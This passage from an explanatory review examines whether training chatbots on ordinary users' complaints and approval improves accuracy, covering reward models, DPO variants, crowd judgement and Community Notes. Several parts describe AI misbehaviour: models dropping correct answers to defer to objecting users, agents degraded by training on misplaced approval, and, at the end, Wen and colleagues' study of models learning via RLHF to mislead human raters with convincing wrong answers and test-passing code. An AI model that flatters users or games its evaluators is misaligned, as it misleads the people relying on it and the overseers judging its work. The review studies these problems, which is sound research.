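Suppose the original answer is "Sydney" and the rewrite is "Canberra". At the start the two copies of the model are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and *σ* gives 0.5. If training doubles the probability of "Canberra" and halves that of "Sydney", the bracket becomes log 2 − log ½ = log 4, and with *β* = 1 the value rises to 0.8. The formula doesn't check which answer is correct, so if the user had insisted on Melbourne and the rewriting model had complied, training would make "Melbourne" more likely in the same way. Even when a complaint is justified, the rewrite may still be wrong, since the models in *Feedback Friction* often failed to apply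 accurate comments. Training would then favor one wrong answer over another.

Jin and colleagues wanted to train Llama 3.1 8B without using ChatGPT's answers, so they kept the users' messages from WildChat and had Llama write new replies. In the resulting conversations, a user may complain about an error that ChatGPT made but Llama did not.

On held-out WildChat conversations, OpenAI's o3 preferred Llama's answers to ChatGPT's original ones 32.5% of the time before Llama was trained and 52.0% afterwards. A version trained on answers that Llama had rewritten without seeing the complaints reached 46.3%, so much of the gain didn't depend on them. Ten people each judged 50 pairs of answers and preferred the complaint-trained model's to the untrained model's 72.6% of the time, though all of these figures measure approval rather than accuracy.

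Filtering made a much larger difference than the complaints did. Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original answer. They also filtered by answer length and score to remove unclear requests. The table shows the gains over the untrained model.

| Training data | Gain on WildChat conversations | Gain on standard preference tests |
|---|---|---|
| All rewrites | 2.5 points | 3.3 points |
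| Filtered rewrites | 23.4 points | 17.7 points |

Jin and colleagues conclude that raw interaction data is too noisy to use unfiltered because it includes vague requests, harmful feedback and complaints that contradict the user's earlier requests. But a filter that predicts approval will naturally do well on tests that measure approval, and it might also discard true corrections. Jin and colleagues base the filter's score on the earlier conversation and the user's preferences, but not on the complaint. Liu, Zhang and Choi's reward model undervalued rewrites under similar conditions. No one has counted how many factual corrections such a filter keeps.

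### Comparing probabilities before and after the complaint

The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, which compares each word's probability with and without the user's next message, needs neither a rewrite nor a reward model. If *x* is the conversation so far, *o* is the user's next message and *y*ᵢ is the *i*-th word of the reply, the word's score is

*A*ᵢ = log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *o*) − log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*)

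Both probabilities also take into account the words of the reply that come before *y*ᵢ. If "Sydney" has a probability of 0.60 without the user's objection and 0.06 with it, its score is log 0.1, or about −2.3. A word that the objection makes no less likely gets a score of zero or above. Training then moves the weights in the direction

∑ᵢ *A*ᵢ ∇ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*)

where ∇ log *P* is the change in the weights that raises a word's probability fastest. A negative score reverses the change and makes the word less likely.

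An advantage of this method is that irrelevant messages usually have little effect. In one example, a user asked for an email to a colleague and then asked what 27 times 4 is. The second message hardly changed the probability of any word in the email, so its words' scores were close to zero. When the user instead asked for a more formal version, informal words such as "Hey" got strongly negative scores.

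The size of a score depends on how readily the model defers to the user, which is a weakness when the user is wrong. A model that abandons a right answer when a user objects in conversation will also lower that answer's probability when it computes these scores. Training could then make the harmful change permanent for all users. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method does not by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones.

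They trained four small models on WildFeedback, a selection of about 3% of WildChat that favours conversations with complaints and requests for changes. To see how much the selection mattered, they also trained Qwen3-8B on a random WildChat sample of the same size.

| Test of Qwen3-8B | Before training | WildFeedback | Random WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (a model judges general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
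| IFEval (following checkable instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, mathematics and coding (a model judges) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing (a model judges) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |

Training on unfiltered conversations did little harm in this experiment, whereas in Jin and colleagues' experiment it produced almost no benefit. The selected conversations still gave better results on every test. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on Arena-Hard's mathematics and coding questions.

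The benefit came from the users' reactions, not the logged answers. When Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to imitate the chatbot's answers in the same conversations, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Many of those answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model.

### A reward model built from users' reactions

Peng and colleagues used the logs to train a reward model, WildReward. They sorted users' reactions into four levels: 1 for a rejection, 2 for pointing out an error, 3 for engaging positively with the answer and 4 for clear satisfaction. After removing neutral messages, they had about 186,000 labelled answers. For each answer, WildReward predicts the probability that the user's reaction would be above each level, and its score is

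*R* = 1 + *P*(above 1) + *P*(above 2) + *P*(above 3)

If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, the score is 2.7.

Level 3 includes relevant follow-up questions, which Peng and colleagues take as a sign that the answer was good. That is often reasonable, but it also counts errors the user didn't notice as good answers. If a chatbot said that Sydney was Australia's capital, and the user believed it and asked about visiting the parliament there, the question would count as approval of a wrong answer.

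The researchers did correct one kind of mistaken feedback. Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a harmful request, and the researchers used gpt-oss-120b to find about 572 such complaints, roughly 0.3% of the data. With this correction, the smaller of two versions of WildReward gave the higher score to a proper refusal in 90.4% of test cases, up from 28.5% without it. But on harmless requests, the share of cases in which WildReward scored a helpful answer above a refusal fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

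A small number of unjustified complaints can substantially change which responses a reward model scores higher, at least on a subject where users tend to make the same mistake. Peng and colleagues could correct these complaints because another model could identify proper refusals. They did not run a similar check on complaints about facts.

Even so, WildReward was good at recognising correct answers. On a hard test that pairs correct answers with wrong ones in a more attractive style, the larger version, with 8 billion weights, rated the correct one higher 69.7% of the time. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. WildReward also came first on a test of picking correct answers from a larger set, with 65.6%, but it was behind several others on another test of this kind, JudgeBench. Peng and colleagues suggest that people complain about long, polished answers that turn out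 to be wrong. These results are the best evidence from the logs that ordinary users' reactions contain information about accuracy as well as taste.

To test whether a chatbot could learn from that information, Peng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write eight answers to each of about 20,000 prompts. They scored the answers with WildReward, then used DPO to train the model to prefer the best to the worst. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 87.9% on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and from 49.6% to 51.6% on the harder problems in MATH-500. Training with ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, gave 86.7% and 49.4%. The largest gains were again in approval, at about 8 points on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

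These gains in accuracy come from real users' feedback and extend to questions on which nobody had corrected the model. But a score doesn't include the right answer, so this method can only increase how often the model gives correct answers that it already gives some of the time. If all eight answers name Sydney as Australia's capital, training can't make the model more likely to say "Canberra", however many users have supplied the right answer.

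Feedback from more people also helps. With the same amount of data, WildReward performed better when the reactions came from ten times as many users. Jin and colleagues found a similar benefit when they compared conversations from 1,268 users with an equal amount of data from 10. One person's odd preferences or isolated mistakes have less influence in a larger group. Errors that many people share, as with the complaints about refusals, do not average out.

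### Effects on accuracy

The three groups that reported gains all used MMLU-Pro exam questions, so their results can be compared on a measure that does not depend on anyone's approval.

| Source of feedback | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations, selected (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 63.3% |
| Real conversations, random (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 62.4% |
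| Reward model trained on real reactions (Peng and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 48.9% |
| Conventional reward model (Peng and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 50.3% |
| Simulated users who report errors in mathematics (Jin and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 44.9% | 50.1% |

The two Llama baselines differ because the groups ran the test differently. With feedback from real users, no score rose by as much as one point. The scores of the other three models that Kleine Buening and colleagues trained changed by 0.3 points or less. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, Qwen3-8B scored 36.6% before training and 36.5% after.

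These results show that training on users' messages doesn't have to reduce a model's knowledge, but not that the model learns facts from those messages. The first finding is useful because fine-tuning on new facts can cause such losses. MMLU-Pro might miss any facts the model did learn, since few WildChat users were discussing exam questions. A better test would take factual corrections from the logs, verify them, and test the trained model on related questions. None of these studies did that, or trained a chatbot with more than 8 billion weights.

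The gain of 5.2 points from simulated users is part of a wider improvement across four tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning, on which the average score of Jin and colleagues' model rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The training conversations covered only mathematics, so the improvement on science questions is a clear case of generalisation. Jin and colleagues knew of no public collection in which real people discuss complex reasoning with a chatbot, so they simulated conversations instead of using WildChat. They started with 10,000 faulty solutions from PRM800K, in which human checkers had marked each step as right or wrong. A simulated user sent a message such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", and Llama rewrote the solution.

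The message never gave the right answer, but it always identified the first step that the human checkers had marked as wrong. Ordinary users, including non-experts, can seldom do that. Unlike with WildChat, Jin and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on solutions that Llama had rewritten without the message, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the error reports. The experiment shows that reliable reports of where an error lies can make a model reason better in general, but not that ordinary users' corrections teach it facts.

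Kongsilp tested training on user approval when the user cannot tell whether the answer was right. Very small models, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights, worked through simulated tasks each day and trained each night on the attempts that a simulated user had approved of. A separate model, trained partly on reactions from WildChat, decided which reactions counted as approval.

An early version of this system for interpreting user reactions scored polite disappointment as success. In a simulated online shop, one user who had received nothing thanked the assistant warmly for trying and left, and the system gave the attempt full marks. After training on one to three such cases on the first night, three of five shopping models almost stopped completing purchases, and they never recovered.

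Kongsilp then built a reader that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. This largely solved the problem of politeness, but it could not help in a customer-service test where customers saw the conversation but not the records the agent was supposed to change. Customers sincerely thanked the agent after it had used the wrong payment method or missed a detail. The reader correctly identified them as satisfied, but 80% of the conversations it selected for training were failures. Over 30 days, the larger model's completion rate on airline tasks fell from 25% to 2%. When the same model trained only on conversations that had actually succeeded, its rate rose from 28% to 35%, although it got worse at other kinds of task.

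## How often non-experts' corrections are right

Like the simulated customers in Kongsilp's experiment, real chatbot users often have little to check an answer against. The share of their objections that are right depends on how well they can tell right answers from wrong ones and on how often the model is wrong.

### The share of objections that are justified

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability *p*, and its users object to a share *d* of its wrong answers and a share *f* of its right ones. Of all its answers, (1 − *p*)*d* are wrong and draw an objection, while *pf* are right and draw one anyway. The share of objections that are justified is therefore

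(1 − *p*)*d* / ((1 − *p*)*d* + *pf*)

The table applies this to users who object to half of the wrong answers (*d* = 0.5) and to one in twenty of the right ones (*f* = 0.05).

| Model's accuracy (*p*) | Justified objections per 1,000 answers | Unjustified objections per 1,000 answers | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 150 | 35 | 81% |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 53% |
| 95% | 25 | 47.5 | 34% |
| 99% | 5 | 49.5 | 9% |

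The users judge equally well in every row, but as the model improves, they have fewer errors to catch and more right answers to doubt by mistake, so a smaller share of their objections is justified. Justified objections outnumber unjustified ones only while the model's accuracy is below *d*/(*d* + *f*), which is 91% here. In practice, *d* probably also falls as the model improves, because the remaining errors tend to be harder to notice. If users caught only a fifth of the errors at 95% accuracy, 17% of their objections would be justified.

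Even then, an objection makes it more likely that the answer is wrong. When a model is 95% accurate, an answer picked at random has a 5% chance of being wrong, but one that these users have objected to has a 34% chance. Objections are therefore a good way to choose which answers an expert should check. Without that check, training the model to avoid every answer that drew an objection would penalise about two right answers for each wrong one.

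The share of objections that are justified also determines whether objecting helps within a conversation. If 34% are justified, 66% of the challenged answers were right to begin with. In Lee's MMLU test, challenging answers raised accuracy on average as long as fewer than 76% of them were initially right. That threshold fell to 59% when the model had to reply briefly. If a model responded to challenges the same way, these users' objections would make it more accurate when it could reason at length, but less accurate when it had to reply briefly.

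A user can be right to object and still offer a wrong replacement. If a chatbot says Australia's capital is Sydney and a user replies "No, it's Melbourne", the objection is justified but the replacement is wrong. When a question has only one right answer, any replacement for a right answer is wrong, so only justified objections can produce right replacements. Suppose every objector offers a replacement, and those whose objections are justified know the right answer 60% of the time. Then 49% of all replacements are right when the model is 70% accurate, but only 21% are right when it is 95% accurate.

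Many people who question a chatbot's answer don't offer a replacement answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) sorts the follow-up questions that people typed after reading a model's answer. In 28.5% of them, people asked for sources or an explanation. In another 9.5%, they challenged the answer without giving a reason, apparently on intuition, as in "Ok, that can't be right."

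### Objections in real conversations

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) comes close to measuring *d* and *f* for the public. Huang selected about 1,800 WildChat conversations from 2023 to 2025 in which the assistant had clearly contradicted or clearly agreed with something the user believed. One model labelled whether the user pushed back in the next message, and a model also judged whether the assistant's position had been correct.

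After the assistant contradicted them, users pushed back 23.8% of the time if it was wrong and 19.3% of the time if it was right. After it agreed with them, the figures were 12.2% and 7.2%. Pushback depended more on whether the assistant had contradicted them than on whether it was right. Users were only 1.2 to 1.7 times as likely to object when the assistant was wrong as when it was right (*d*/*f*), compared with 10 times for the users in the table above. At those ratios, only 6 to 8% of objections to a model that is 95% accurate would be justified. In Huang's sample, where the assistant was wrong more often, about three in ten objections were justified, judging by these rates.

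These conversations are not typical, since Huang picked ones where the assistant took an explicit stand, and a "wrong" contradiction was often an unwarranted refusal rather than a factual error. The correctness labels are also uncertain, because the two judging models agreed only moderately. When Claude Opus 5.5 relabelled 150 of the contradictions, users had pushed back against 27% of those it labelled wrong and 14% of those it labelled right, which raises the ratio to about two.

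Huang also had models play the user in the same conversations. A simulated user based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was much more discerning than the real users. When the assistant contradicted the user, the simulated user pushed back 48.8% of the time if the assistant was wrong and 21.1% of the time if it was right. It also disputed 58.1% of the assistant's wrong agreements with the user it was playing. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole because the crossing takes forever when seen from outside. The assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees the crossing. The real user then restated the argument, while the simulated user explained why it fails. Telling the simulator to use only the knowledge the user had shown reduced this tendency but didn't remove it.

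If the simulated users in other experiments on corrections resemble this one, they are better than people at objecting only to errors, so training or testing a model on their objections will overstate how much it would benefit from the public's.

### Pooling many judgements

A company might hope that individual mistakes cancel out when it combines many people's judgements. Suppose *n* people, an odd number, vote on whether an answer is right. Each votes independently and is correct with probability *q*. The probability that the majority is correct is

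∑ C(*n*, *k*) *q*^*k* (1 − *q*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. With eleven voters who are each correct 60% of the time, the majority is correct about 75% of the time, and with 101 such voters about 98%. If each voter is correct only 40% of the time, the majority of eleven is correct about 25% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 2%. Pooling strengthens whichever tendency the voters already have.

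It can do the same for objections. Suppose ten people see the same answer, and the company acts only if at least three object. With *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.05, this rule flags 95% of wrong answers and about 1% of right ones. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, the share of flagged answers that are wrong rises from 34% to 81%. With the rates Huang found after contradictions, the same rule would flag 44% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, and that share would rise only from 6% to 7%.

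A chatbot normally shows each answer to one person, so a company can pool objections this way only for questions that many people ask, or by showing the answer to others. Pooling also requires voters' errors to be independent, which is often unrealistic. For example, suppose half of the questions are easy, with 80% of people correct, and the other half involve a common misconception, with 40% correct. One person would be correct 60% of the time on average, and a majority of eleven 62% of the time, compared with 75% if errors were independent. A very large crowd would be correct only 50% of the time, worse than one person, because it would almost certainly get every question involving a misconception wrong.

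On open questions, the most common answer can be right even when most people are wrong. If 40% of people name Canberra as Australia's capital and the rest split among Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and Brisbane, Canberra can still win. But if most of those who are wrong share the misconception that the capital is Sydney, Sydney can get more votes than Canberra.

Self-selection can distort feedback even when most people know the answer. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells 100 people that Australia's capital is Canberra. Eighty know this and say nothing, while twenty believe the capital is Sydney and ten of them complain. All the recorded feedback is wrong, although 80% of the people are right. People who volunteer feedback may also be unusual in other ways, and some people who talked to Meta's BlenderBot 3 sent low-quality messages.

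Community Notes, on the social network X, has similar problems. Volunteers write notes on posts that they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. According to *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026), the most active tenth of contributors write about 58% of the notes. *Trust the crowd* cites research showing that crowdsourced fact-checkers check claims more often when they come from people with opposing views. Contributors can also write notes saying that a post is not misleading, but X never displays these under the post.

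Giving more weight to reliable people can help. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating each person's error rates without knowing the right answers. It starts by assuming the majority's answer on each item is right and measures how often each person agrees with those answers. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the people who agreed more often, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

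If a voter is equally likely to err in either direction, the appropriate weight is log(*q*/(1 − *q*)). Someone who is correct 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and someone who is correct 60% of the time gets 0.41, so it takes six of the less accurate voters to outvote one of the more accurate. A person who is correct half the time gets a weight of zero. For objections, the method can estimate a separate *d* and *f* for each user. An objection then multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by that user's *d*/*f*, which would be 10 for the users in the first table and about 1.2 for the WildChat users whom the assistant had contradicted.

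The method requires several people to judge the same items, and it doesn't correct misconceptions that most of them share. If most users think Australia's capital is Sydney, the provisional verdict is Sydney, and a user who correctly answers Canberra is rated as less reliable. Developers can reduce this risk by including test questions whose answers they have verified.

Asking people about their expertise is less reliable than testing them. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers judged whether "they" in a text was singular or plural. Those who claimed expertise in English scored 68.5% and the others 69.0%, while students recruited locally scored 80.8%. The study suggests that the recruitment website had not made clear what kind of expertise was meant.

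### Crowds that came close to experts

Lay crowds have matched professional fact-checkers when researchers controlled who judged which items. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Allen, Arechar and colleagues tested lay judgments of 207 news articles that Facebook had selected, mostly because its systems flagged them as possibly misleading or because they were spreading widely. They recruited 1,128 Americans from an online labour market to rate 20 articles each after reading only the headline and opening lines. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article in detail.

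The fact-checkers' accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When lay raters could see the publisher's name, the average rating of a politically balanced group of eight had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not statistically significantly different from 0.62. Without the publisher's name, it took twelve raters to do about as well. With 22 raters who saw the name, the correlation was 0.66, significantly higher than the one among the fact-checkers. The comparison somewhat favours the lay raters, because they were compared with the average of three fact-checkers, which varies less by chance than one fact-checker's ratings.

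Allen and colleagues also compared true articles with ones that the fact-checkers had not rated true. Given one of each, a crowd of 26 rated the true one higher 86% of the time. The figure was 90 to 92% for articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed and 74 to 78% for the others. All three agreed on only 49% of the articles, so matching a fact-checker was a modest standard. But the crowd did best where there was a clear right answer, which is also where a factual correction to a chatbot would be most useful.

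In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests in which X users asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether a post was true. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them true. By Grok's verdicts, then, people who doubted a post enough to ask were about as likely to be doubting an accurate post as an inaccurate one. Users who state a correction may be more certain than these users, who only asked a question.

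Contributors to Community Notes did better on the same posts. They wrote notes flagging 25.4% of the posts that Grok judged false and 10.0% of those it judged true. X displays a flagging note only if raters with differing political views find it helpful, and 7.0% of the false posts and 1.6% of the true ones had a displayed note. By these figures, about 71% of all flagged posts were false, compared with about 81% of those with a displayed note. The review made the notes more reliable, but more than 90% of the false posts had no displayed note.

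The displayed notes may be more accurate than this suggests, because 37% of the notes on posts that Grok judged true added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim. Grok's verdicts are also imperfect. In a sample, a Perplexity model agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones.

Other evidence on Community Notes is favourable, but it often doesn't measure whether the notes are right. *Trust the crowd* reports that crowdsourced fact-checks reduce people's confidence in misinformation as much as expert ones do, which shows only that they are persuasive. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) cites earlier research in which small, diverse groups identified misinformation about as precisely as professionals. It adds that contributors often rely on those professionals' work, so a crowd may do worse on subjects that no expert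 has covered.

### Errors that lay readers miss

People do worse when they judge fluent answers on their own. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers, which came from the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. Twelve programmers compared some of these answers with human-written ones, giving 56 pairs of ratings.

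The programmers failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time, so they caught 61%, more than the half assumed in the first table. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. Seven of the twelve said that its thorough, readable explanations had made a wrong answer convincing. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between missing an error and lacking expertise in the topic, but twelve people are too few to rule one out. The results do not show how often the programmers rejected right answers, so we cannot tell what share of their objections would have been justified.

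*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) provides both rates for answers to questions that patients had sent to a telemedicine site. Four physicians sorted answers written by GPT-3, a model from 2020, into high and low accuracy. In one experiment, 96 members of the public judged ten answers each without knowing who had written them. They called 95% of the high-accuracy answers and 87% of the low-accuracy ones valid. If rejecting an answer counts as an objection, *f* was 5% and *d* only 13%.

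The participants called 81% of real doctors' answers valid, a smaller share than for GPT-3's low-accuracy answers. Some of the low-accuracy answers were not plainly wrong, since physicians had mostly marked them "maybe". The participants were also only imagining themselves as the patient, and someone who is ill might read more carefully.

The table compares these rates with the others. Its last column shows how many objections would be justified if the model were 95% accurate and people could still tell right answers from wrong ones equally well.

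| Who objected, and to what | Share of wrong items | Share of right items | *d*/*f* | Justified at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the first table | 50% | 5% | 10 | 34% |
| WildChat users, after the assistant contradicted them | 23.8% | 19.3% | 1.2 | 6% |
| WildChat users, after the assistant agreed with them | 12.2% | 7.2% | 1.7 | 8% |
| Lay readers of medical answers | 13% | 5% | 2.6 | 12% |
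| Community Notes contributors, all flagging notes | 25.4% | 10.0% | 2.5 | 12% |
| Community Notes, displayed notes only | 7.0% | 1.6% | 4.4 | 19% |

None of the measured groups comes near a ratio of 10. The last column is not a forecast, because posts on X differ from a chatbot's answers and a newer model makes different mistakes from GPT-3. Still, people's judgement would have to improve a lot for most of their objections to an accurate model to be justified.

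More recent comparisons with experts have found similar results, although they are small or measure something other than accuracy. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to questions written as a patient might ask them. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between models, with ChatGPT highest on accuracy and lowest on potential harm. The laypeople rated all the models favourably, with little difference between them. They found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated those answers more accurate and complete, but they put more trust in Gemini's answers when physicians considered them accurate.

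*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 288 people in total, using advice on British traffic, planning and property law. In the first two, participants who did not know who had written the advice were also more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's. In the third, participants could tell the two kinds of text apart better than chance. Because the experiments measured willingness to act, they show that a lawyer's expertise did not make the advice more attractive to participants, but not that participants preferred worse advice.

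Experts and non-experts can disagree even when no facts are involved. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), at least one crowdworker thought that a reply validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding in 48% of the conversations where experts considered the reply dismissive. One such crowdworker was enough for a conversation to count, so the figure doesn't show how often the crowd as a whole was wrong.

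*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 conversations and found 12 answers with factual claims. Nine of those answers contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly inaccurate numbers or invented book titles credited to real authors. Users did not always notice them, and two chose the option with the most mistakes. The users ranged from an expert on Italian comics, who kept testing the model until it invented something, to someone who asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda.

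### What separates good corrections from bad ones

The comics expert and the vaccine sceptic both challenged the model, but they differed in whether they could recognise an error in the subject. A system that only counts objections would treat them alike. Some errors are visible to almost anyone. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, one participant pointed out that 213 isn't two thirds of 430, and another that none of the cited sources mentioned gorillas. Such objections are probably right far more often than ones based on intuition, but they made up only about 5% of the follow-up questions.

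Other errors look like correct statements. In one case that Schneiders and colleagues used, a neighbour seems about to demolish a house without permission. The lawyer's advice cites section 57 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, and the model's cites section 196. A lay reader can't tell from the wording which section applies. Training may make such errors harder to spot, since models can learn to produce answers that raters find convincing without becoming more accurate.

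Access to sources helps people see errors. Every programmer in the Stack Overflow study tested code from at least one answer, and they tended to miss errors when checking required running code in a full programming environment or reading long documentation. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) found links to professional fact-checks in 7% of the Community Notes that raters considered helpful and 1% of those they considered unhelpful. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* reports a similar pattern for unbiased sources in general. Both Community Notes findings are about raters' judgments, so they are only indirect evidence about accuracy.

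Sources are not always necessary, however. The raters in Allen and colleagues' experiment did no research, and seeing the publisher's name raised their correlation with the fact-checkers by only 0.03 to 0.06. But they were judging news headlines, which most adults know something about, and the researchers averaged many independent ratings of each one. A patient reading an answer about drug interactions lacks that background knowledge and judges the answer alone.

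Time and incentives affect which answers people judge. Recruited raters judge whatever researchers assign them, and MIT News put the cost of Allen and colleagues' method at about $0.90 per story. Volunteers can skip hard cases. In *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) studied 2,250 posts about vaccines that Community Notes contributors had flagged as misleading, and asked 382 other people how believable each post was and how hard it would be to check. Notes were displayed on 9.3% of the posts rated easiest to check and 5.0% of those rated hardest.

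Contributors wrote just as many notes on hard-to-check posts as on easy ones. The shortfall came from raters, who gave the best note on the hardest posts nearly 25 fewer ratings than the best note on the easiest. Raters did not reject those notes more often, so Wack and colleagues conclude that they were avoiding the effort of checking. Posts that were both hard to check and believable had the lowest rate, 4.6%.

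A chatbot user has even less reason to make that effort. Checking a doubtful answer may take longer than asking the question did, and reporting the result mostly benefits other people. Users are therefore likely to report mostly obvious mistakes rather than the plausible ones that most need correcting.

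## What models learn from mistaken or dishonest feedback

Training a model on feedback that is 30% wrong does not make the model wrong 30% of the time, because the effect depends on the kind of error. Random errors partly cancel out, while errors in the same direction accumulate. If false ratings target one obscure subject, there may be no accurate ratings to offset them.

### Random mistakes

In preference training, a mistaken rating reverses a pair of answers, so the worse one counts as better. Suppose 100 users compare "Canberra" with "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, and 20 of them press the wrong button. Eighty pairs push the model's weights towards "Canberra" and 20 push them towards "Sydney". At the start of training every pair pushes equally hard, so the net effect equals that of 60 correct pairs. If mistakes reverse a share *ε* of the pairs, the net push is 1 − 2*ε* times what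 it would be without mistakes, and it favours the right answer as long as *ε* is below one half.

When some preference pairs are reversed, so that the worse answer is marked as better, the training signal is harder to tell from chance, and training needs more data. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows, for a simplified class of models, that if a share *ε* of the pairs is reversed, its noise-tolerant method needs roughly 1/(1 − 2*ε*)² times as many pairs to do as well as training on clean ones. That is about 3 times as many when 20% are reversed, 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

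In experiments too, the benefit of training falls slowly as errors increase, then steeply. For *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used a large reward model to judge which of two answers was better, reversed some of its verdicts, and trained a small model on the result. They measured the win rate, the share of prompts on which the reward model preferred the trained model's answer to one from before preference training. Below 30% reversed pairs, ten more points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, they could lower it by 20 to 30. Training still helped slightly at 45% but did harm at 50%. Gao and colleagues cite an estimate that 19 to 37% of crowd workers' preferences are wrong, which puts real data mostly in the range where the win rate falls slowly.

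Ordinary DPO makes poor use of this cancellation because the pushes do not stay equal. Each pair pushes with a force of 1 − *σ*(Δ), where Δ is the quantity inside *σ* in the DPO formula and measures how far training has raised the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Once the model has learned a pair, Δ is large and the force is close to zero. A pair that contradicts what the model has learned from the others might have a Δ of −5, which gives a force of 0.99. Reversed pairs often end up in this position, so these mistaken pairs tend to push the model hardest.

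Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, replace *σ*(Δ) with

(*e*^Δ + *a*) / (*e*^Δ + 1), where *a* = *ε*/(1 − *ε*)

and *ε* is the developers' guess at the share of reversed pairs. If they guess zero, this is ordinary DPO. If they guess 20%, the pair with a Δ of −5 pushes with a force of only 0.02. In theory, guessing too high does no harm. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' method, rDPO, works differently. If *L* is the ordinary loss for a pair as labelled and *L*′ the loss with the two answers swapped, rDPO minimises

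[(1 − *ε*)*L* − *εL*′] / (1 − 2*ε*)

On average, the contributions of the reversed pairs then cancel exactly, provided that *ε* is right.

Wang and colleagues compared these methods by reversing labels in a set of human preferences about chat replies. The table gives win rates for Llama 3.2 3B against the same model before preference training, with GPT-5 as the judge. The data already contained some errors before the researchers added any.

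| Training method | No added errors | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Dr.DPO, another noise-tolerant method | 88.2% | 88.2% | 81.6% |
| rDPO | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.4% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |

The ranking varied with the task. On summaries with 40% of labels reversed, Dr.DPO scored highest at 82.9%, compared with 77.2% for Wang and colleagues' method.

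All of these figures measure approval, and they may understate how much wrong ratings harm factual accuracy. Thousands of ratings teach a model to be clear and polite, so a few wrong ones hardly matter. But perhaps only one rating concerns the capital of Palau, and if it is wrong, no others correct it. Feedback can also be wrong more often than in any of these experiments. As the previous section showed, most objections to an accurate chatbot may be unjustified, in which case collecting more of them would make the model worse. A noise-tolerant method could add to the damage by discounting the minority of correct ratings as likely mistakes.

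### Errors that lean the same way

Methods built for random errors can fail when the errors follow a pattern, because a consistent bias looks like a real preference and more data reinforces it. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports an experiment in which the researchers reversed preference pairs based on answer length to create a bias towards short answers. Dr.DPO did worse than ordinary DPO when 20% or more of the pairs were reversed.

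Human raters have a consistent bias towards answers that sound right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when a model trains on such raters' approval. One model, built on Llama 2 7B, answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with a reward model that imitated people's judgements of such arguments and, in a separate run, with a reward model learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. Another model, of similar size, wrote programs. To imitate a hurried human check, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

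Afterwards, 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged answers from before and after training. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

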